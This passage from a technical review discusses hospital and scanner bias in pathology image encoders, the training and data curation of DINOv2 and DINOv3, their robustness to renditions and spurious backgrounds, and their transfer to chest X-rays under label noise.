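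A head might avoid this problem by giving little weight to the features that reveal the hospital. De Jong and colleagues found that patches whose hospital misled the nearest-neighbour classifier also tended to mislead a logistic regression. This suggests that a head may not avoid the problem, but some patches may simply be hard for any classifier.

The danger is greatest when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the data used to fit the head. BIFOLD describes a classifier that had learned to associate one hospital with healthy tissue, and then confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal. Such correlations also arise unintentionally. In The Cancer Genome Atlas, one of the largest public collections, each tissue source code belongs to one combination of institution and cancer type, so the code identifies the cancer type.

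Changing the stain or scanner does not always have a large effect on diagnosis. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* tested seven AI models on soft-tissue tumours while deliberately varying both. UNI2, Virchow and TITAN held up well, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied staining. However, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* cites a study in which different scanners digitised the same slides. The models ranked the cases about equally well on every scanner, but their estimated probabilities shifted, which could move a patient across the threshold for a diagnosis or further testing.

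### Removing the hospital trace

De Jong and colleagues argue that removing the features that indicate the hospital after pre-training could damage those that indicate disease, because patients also differ between hospitals and the two sets of features probably overlap. They are answering the objection that self-supervised training is supposed to capture differences between images, including real differences between hospitals, so perhaps the head should deal with them.

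Corrections applied outside the encoder have had limited success. The PathoROB researchers combined a method that makes staining more uniform with one that adjusts the features for each centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that the combination did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between centres.

Further training of the encoder has worked better. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* describes SPECTRA, a method that uses tissue stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines. Each matching pair shows the same place in the tissue under two different combinations of stain and scanner. All the negatives for a query come from the same combination as its positive, so the encoder cannot use stain or scanner to find the match. Ordinary cropping does not vary the stain or scanner between views. The method requires no diagnostic labels.

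SPECTRA raised the PathoROB index of all seven encoders tested, including Phikon-v2 (from 0.470 to 0.836) and Virchow2 (from 0.861 to 0.909). These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers also used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. In a separate test with stains or scanners left out of training, each encoder had to find the same place in the tissue among 256 candidates. When only the scanner differed, accuracy rose from 75–98% to more than 99% for every encoder. When the stain differed, it rose from 56–83% to 88–93%.

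Filiot and colleagues obtained similar improvements with ten encoders, raising the average index from 0.72 to 0.87, but they have not described their method in enough detail for others to repeat it. They also report small average gains in predicting gene activity and classifying whole slides. Contrary to what de Jong and colleagues feared, an encoder can therefore lose much of its information about the hospital without losing what it has learned about disease.

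A better index does not always mean better classification. On PathoROB's own images, SPECTRA changed the average accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier by at most half a point in either direction. Each class in those images comes from more than one hospital, so the hospital is a less useful shortcut than it would be in a biased training set.

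## DINOv2 and DINOv3: training on very large image collections

Chen, Xie and He pre-trained their transformers on ImageNet and left larger models and datasets to future work. Researchers at Meta have since scaled up both. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) trained a transformer with 1.1 billion parameters on 142 million images. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) trained one with 6.7 billion parameters on a collection more than ten times as large. Neither encoder learned from labels or captions, and both are usually tested frozen, with only a linear head fitted on top.

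### Matching crops and hidden patches

Both encoders learn by self-distillation, with a student, a teacher and crops as in the original DINO, but some of the student's patches are now blank, which gives it a second task. A training step goes as follows:

1. Each network produces a class token, which is a vector that summarises the crop, and one vector for every patch.
2. A small extra network scores the class token against a long list of prototypes, which act as categories without names. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. DINOv2 has about 128,000 prototypes and DINOv3 about 256,000.
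3. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for a different crop of the same image.
4. For each blank patch, the student also learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the visible patch.

Both tasks use the same loss, where p_t and p_s are the probabilities from the teacher and the student:

L = −Σ p_t log p_s

Suppose there are three prototypes, and the teacher's probabilities for them are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, while the student's are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is 0.836. It would fall to its minimum of 0.639 if the student's probabilities matched the teacher's.

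To prevent collapse, the Sinkhorn-Knopp procedure adjusts the teacher's probabilities so that each batch uses the prototypes about equally. Another term in the loss pushes each image's vector away from its nearest neighbour in the batch. Assran and colleagues linked this kind of preference for equal groups to lost features, so a balanced image collection should suit the method.

The second task, like matching crops, does not separate an object from its background, because a blank patch of water is easy to predict from the water around it.

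### Choosing the images

Oquab and colleagues began with 1.2 billion web images and several curated datasets, including the full ImageNet. They removed images that nearly duplicated each other or a benchmark test image, then used a self-supervised encoder to turn every remaining image into a vector. For each image in a large curated dataset, they usually retrieved the four most similar web images, and for small datasets they sampled from clusters of similar images.

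The retrieval used no labels or text. But people had built ImageNet by collecting photographs for a list of categories, so human categories still influenced which web images DINOv2 learned from.

For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. They clustered these by similarity at five levels, from 200 million small clusters to 25,000 large ones, and sampled evenly across the clusters to obtain 1.689 billion images. They added several public datasets and images retrieved in the same way as for DINOv2. A tenth of the training batches contained only ImageNet-1k photographs, again without their labels.

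They compared the selection methods in shorter training runs:

| Pre-training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet | iNaturalist 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected pool | 84.8% | 70.3% | 70.1% |
| Clustering | 85.4% | 72.3% | 81.3% |
| Retrieval | 86.7% | 70.7% | 86.0% |
| Full mixture | 87.2% | 72.8% | 87.0% |

Selecting the training images helped a lot on iNaturalist, a dataset of plant and animal species, but added only 2.5 points on ObjectNet, a test of household objects in unusual positions. Retrieval helped more than clustering on ImageNet, one of the datasets used to guide retrieval, but less than clustering on ObjectNet.

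### Keeping the patches distinct

With longer training, ImageNet accuracy kept rising, but after about 200,000 steps the encoder became worse at segmentation, which assigns a category to every pixel. The features of patches showing unrelated things had begun to resemble each other and the class token.

Siméoni and colleagues corrected this with Gram anchoring. A Gram matrix lists the similarity of every pair of patches in an image. After a million steps, they added a loss that pulls the student's matrix, X_S X_Sᵀ, towards that of an earlier version of the teacher, X_G X_Gᵀ:

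L_Gram = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

Each row of X is one patch's vector, rescaled to length 1. If a bird patch and a water patch had a similarity of 0.1 in the earlier teacher and 0.5 in the student, the loss would push the student's similarity back down toward 0.1. The vectors can change as long as their similarities stay close to the earlier ones.

With the final version of the Gram anchoring loss, the segmentation score on one benchmark rose from 50.3 to 55.7, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 88.2% to 88.0%. Gram anchoring is therefore unlikely to explain much of DINOv3's improvement in classification, which uses the class token.

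### Drawings, renditions and difficult photographs

Siméoni and colleagues fitted heads on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested them on several other datasets. Four of these differ from ImageNet in the following ways:

| Test set | Contents | Relation to spurious cues |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions | Mainly changes style and texture |
| ImageNet Sketch | Drawings of the ImageNet classes | Removes colour and most backgrounds, but does not swap backgrounds between classes |
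| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | Includes misleading contexts among other difficulties |
| ObjectNet | Household objects in varied rooms, positions and viewpoints | Weakens the usual link between object and background, but also changes the viewpoint |

Of the four benchmarks, ObjectNet comes closest to testing for reliance on spurious cues, but an error on it could come from either an unfamiliar viewing angle or a misleading background. Unlike Waterbirds, none of the four reports accuracy for each combination of label and cue.

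The results for frozen encoders were:

| Encoder | Trained with | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B | Labels | 89.5% | 94.3% | – | 83.8% | 74.3% |
| Perception Encoder | Captions | 89.3% | 92.2% | 71.9% | 89.0% | 80.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | Captions | 89.1% | 92.2% | 71.8% | 84.6% | 78.6% |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 87.3% | 81.1% | 65.4% | 81.7% | 66.4% |
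| DINOv3 | Images alone | 88.4% | 91.1% | 71.3% | 86.9% | 79.0% |

DINOv3 improved on DINOv2 by 10.0 points on ImageNet-R, 5.9 on Sketch, 5.2 on ImageNet-A and 12.6 on ObjectNet, but by only 1.1 points on ImageNet itself. It also had the lowest error of the frozen encoders on corrupted photographs.

This closed most of the gap to encoders trained with captions, but the Perception Encoder still led on all four test sets. The label-trained ViT-22B did better than DINOv3 on ImageNet-R and worse on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. The ViT-22B figures come from an earlier study with a somewhat different test procedure, so small differences mean little. The table shows no general advantage for training without labels.

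### Size, resolution and data

DINOv3 differs from DINOv2 in size, training length, images and resolution, as well as in its loss. Siméoni and colleagues also trained smaller encoders to copy the largest one, and these reveal how much size matters:

| DINOv3 encoder | Parameters | ImageNet, corrected labels | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21 million | 87.0% | 60.4% | 50.9% |
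| ViT-B | 86 million | 89.3% | 76.7% | 64.1% |
| ViT-L | 300 million | 90.2% | 88.1% | 74.8% |
| ViT-H+ | 840 million | 90.3% | 90.0% | 78.6% |
| ViT-7B | 6.7 billion | 90.4% | 91.1% | 79.0% |

The largest encoder was 3.4 points more accurate than the smallest on ordinary photographs and about 30 points more accurate on renditions. However, encoder size cannot fully explain DINOv3's gains, because the DINOv3 ViT-L beat a DINOv2 encoder of the same size by 9.0 points on ImageNet-R and 10.1 on ObjectNet, though the DINOv3 model had a much larger teacher.

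Image resolution can change a comparison as much as the choice of encoder. Siméoni and colleagues tested two large ConvNeXts, one trained on the labels of the full ImageNet and the other trained to copy DINOv3. On ObjectNet, the DINOv3 version led by 4.3 points with images 256 pixels wide (59.3% against 55.0%) and by 17.5 points at 512 pixels (65.2% against 47.7%). The gap widened largely because the label-trained network did worse at the higher resolution. On ImageNet-R, the DINOv3 version led by almost 23 points at the lower resolution. It had benefited indirectly, through DINOv3, from a much larger and more varied image collection, which probably included many more drawings and artworks.

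More parameters and more images don't guarantee better results either. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) used DINOv2's method to train Web-DINO, a family of encoders with up to 7 billion parameters, on 2 billion web images. In tests by Siméoni and colleagues, the largest Web-DINO encoder beat DINOv2 on ObjectNet (69.7%) but lost to it on ImageNet-R, Sketch and ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-A it scored 71.6%, ten points below DINOv2, which is about a sixth of its size. Fan and colleagues note that DINOv2's training images are more closely related to standard vision benchmarks than Web-DINO's.

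### The same images with and without captions

A fairer test of the objective uses the same images for each method. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained a ViT-B/16 with DINO and another with CLIP's method on the same 10 million web images, for the same number of passes. Only CLIP received the captions. Linear-probe accuracy was:

| Test set | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
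| ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 53.0% | 53.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 82.8% | 86.0% |
| Car models | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| Bird species | 52.3% | 43.0% |

ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.1 are newly collected test sets for the original ImageNet and CIFAR-10 classes. DINO and CLIP both scored about 13 points lower on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10.1, DINO scored 6.1 points lower than on CIFAR-10, and CLIP scored 7.9 points lower. Captions therefore made little difference to this mild kind of shift, although they helped greatly with cars and birds.

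Yiming Liu and colleagues conclude that the scale of the training data determines robustness, but they did not vary scale while holding everything else fixed. The released DINO encoder, trained on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, scored 65.5% on ImageNet-V2, 12 points higher than their version trained on 10 million web images. The released encoder had also made more passes through its training data, and its training images were much more similar to the test images.

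Among pairs of images that one encoder represented as similar and the other did not, CLIP tended to match images by type of object or by text, and DINO by colour and style. Colour can be a core cue for recognising a flower but a spurious one for a digit, so this difference could help or harm either encoder.

Fan and colleagues made a similar comparison at a much larger scale, training CLIP and Web-DINO encoders of equal size on the same 2 billion images. They mainly tested each frozen encoder by connecting it to a language model that answered questions about pictures. CLIP did better at smaller sizes, but its average score largely stopped improving beyond 3 billion parameters, and Web-DINO scored higher from 5 billion upwards. When they trained Web-DINO on ImageNet-1k instead, larger models did no better than smaller ones.

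The choice of images also affected how well the encoder handled text. Fan and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Web-DINO on only the 1.3% of images that contained charts, tables or documents, repeating them to keep the amount of training constant. Its score on questions about text and charts rose from 26.8% to 40.4%, above the 36.1% of a CLIP encoder trained on the full collection. In Kauffmann and colleagues' truck experiment, a text logo easily misled only CLIP, but a self-supervised encoder trained on enough images containing text might also be vulnerable.

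### Worst-group accuracy with DINOv2

Direct tests with known spurious cues come from Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026), in *A²*. They fitted heads to frozen DINOv2 encoders, first on the biased training data and then with DFR. In the one-to-one version of Spawrious, each dog breed has its own location, while in the many-to-many version groups of breeds share groups of locations. MetaShift Animals has eight kinds of animal and uses new surroundings in the test, so its score is for the worst class. The small encoder has 21 million parameters and the giant one 1.1 billion:

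| Benchmark | Small, ordinary head | Giant, ordinary head | Small, DFR | Giant, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.7% | 92.8% | 90.4% | 96.4% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 71.7% | 77.7% | 74.9% | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 25.0% | 52.4% | 49.9% | 73.9% |
| MetaShift, cats and dogs | 56.0% | 76.8% | 54.5% | 74.2% |
| MetaShift Animals | 63.2% | 75.9% | 72.0% | 76.6% |

The giant encoder did better in every comparison. Without any group labels, its ordinary head came close on Waterbirds to what DFR achieves with an ImageNet ResNet-50. But as Izmailov and colleagues warned, Waterbirds is an easy test for a large encoder that has learned from many bird photographs.

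Spawrious is harder. On the many-to-many version, refitting the head raised the giant encoder's score by 21.5 points. The encoder's features contained much more information about the breeds than the ordinary head used, so a classifier built on a very large self-supervised encoder can still rely on the background. Refitting the head did not help with cats and dogs.

The table doesn't include an encoder of similar size trained with labels on similar data, so it can't show whether training without labels contributed to the giant encoder's scores. A version of CLIP that classified from class names, with no fitted head, had a worst-group accuracy of 82.1% on the many-to-many version of Spawrious but only 46.9% on Waterbirds, even though it had never seen the biased training data.

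### Smaller encoders locate objects better

Larger self-supervised encoders tend to focus less of their attention on the labelled object. Rammohan and colleagues measured how much of the class token's attention in the last layer fell inside the box around that object. On Waterbirds, the share was 76.7% for the smallest DINOv3 transformer and 57.7% for the largest. The smallest model also had the highest share in the DINO, DINOv2, masked autoencoder and iBOT families. CLIP-style encoders showed no consistent trend, and a small transformer trained with labels located objects poorly.

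Register tokens may be part of the explanation. These extra tokens do not represent any patch of the image, and a transformer can use them to store general information. In the giant DINOv2 with registers, the share of attention on these tokens rose from 41% in the 32nd of its 40 layers to 55% in the last. The remaining attention on the patches also became less concentrated on the bird. The two smaller DINOv2 encoders that Rammohan and colleagues examined did not show this late decline.

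The A² method uses a small encoder to choose where to crop an image and a large encoder to extract features from the crops. With the giant DINOv2 as the large encoder, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.8% on full images, 94.4% on crops chosen by the small encoder, and 89.9% on crops chosen by the giant encoder itself. On many-to-many Spawrious, cropping raised the giant encoder's score from 52.4% to 64.6%, but on MetaShift Animals it lowered the score from 75.9% to 70.8%. The method works only when the label depends on the main object and the spurious cue lies elsewhere in the image, so it is unsuitable for CelebA, where hair and gender are both visible in the same face.

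The small encoder localises better than the giant encoder but is not more robust. Used alone on full images, it had lower worst-group accuracy on all five benchmarks. An attention map shows where the class token takes information from, but robustness also depends on the quality of that information.

The trend also depends on how objects are located. Siméoni and colleagues used similarities between patches instead of the class token's attention, and counted how often the resulting box matched a labelled object. On one standard dataset, the box matched in 66.1% of images for the 6.7-billion-parameter DINOv3, 55.6% for the giant DINOv2, and 61.1% for a small encoder from the original DINO. Large models can therefore keep precise location information in their patches even when the class token's attention is spread widely.

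DINOv3 is no longer the strongest encoder for every task of this kind. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduced LingBot-Vision, a self-supervised transformer with 1 billion parameters that estimated depth in indoor scenes more accurately than the largest DINOv3. During its training, the teacher predicts where the boundaries in an image are, and the student reconstructs the patches that contain them. An encoder that represents outlines well might also represent a bird's shape well, but depth estimation does not test whether a classifier would use that shape instead of the background.

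### Chest X-rays and wrong labels

In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) tested DINOv3 on chest X-rays, which are very unlike its training data. They fine-tuned encoders on seven collections totalling 816,183 X-rays and scored them by AUC, averaged over the findings in each collection.

With images 224 pixels wide, DINOv3 had no consistent lead over DINOv2. At 512 pixels, a DINOv3 ViT-B led by 0.4 to 1.3 points in all six adult collections, but the children's collection showed no clear difference. The largest DINOv3, used frozen, did worse than the best fine-tuned smaller network in every collection. On ChestX-ray14, for example, it scored 77.7% against 82.3%. A frozen encoder that does well on drawings and household objects may therefore still need training for a specialised task.

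Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also trained on X-rays from one source and tested on two others. At 512 pixels, the DINOv3 ViT-B scored 78.0% and 80.6% on the new collections, and a label-trained ViT-B scored 76.7% and 79.7%. Moving to the new collections lowered DINOv3's scores by 1.2 and 2.3 points, and the label-trained network's by 0.9 and 2.3. DINOv3 was more accurate at the new hospitals because it started out more accurate, and its accuracy fell by about as much as the label-trained network's.

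In another experiment, they randomly changed up to 40% of the training labels in one adult collection and fine-tuned three ViT-B networks. DINOv3 led with clean labels and came last with the most noise:

| Pre-training | Clean labels | 40% label noise | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 90.3% | 77.9% | 12.4 |
| DINOv2 | 89.0% | 80.3% | 8.7 |
| ImageNet labels | 86.4% | 80.7% | 5.6 |

The error margins understate the uncertainty of the reversal, because they come from resampling the test images and not from repeating the training. At 20% noise, DINOv3 led the label-trained network by 7.3 points, so that network scored about 77.3%. It did better with twice as much noise, so its scores must vary by several points for reasons other than noise. DINOv3's score also fell by 33.9 points on a single finding, atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), which accounts for about three of the 12.4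 points it lost on average over 11 findings.

Unlike a spurious cue, random label errors don't give the classifier a misleading pattern to learn. Freezing some features limited the harm from wrong labels in Ye and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment, but Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained the whole encoder on noisy labels in their X-ray test. Repeating that test with frozen encoders would show whether the noise had damaged DINOv3's features or only the head.
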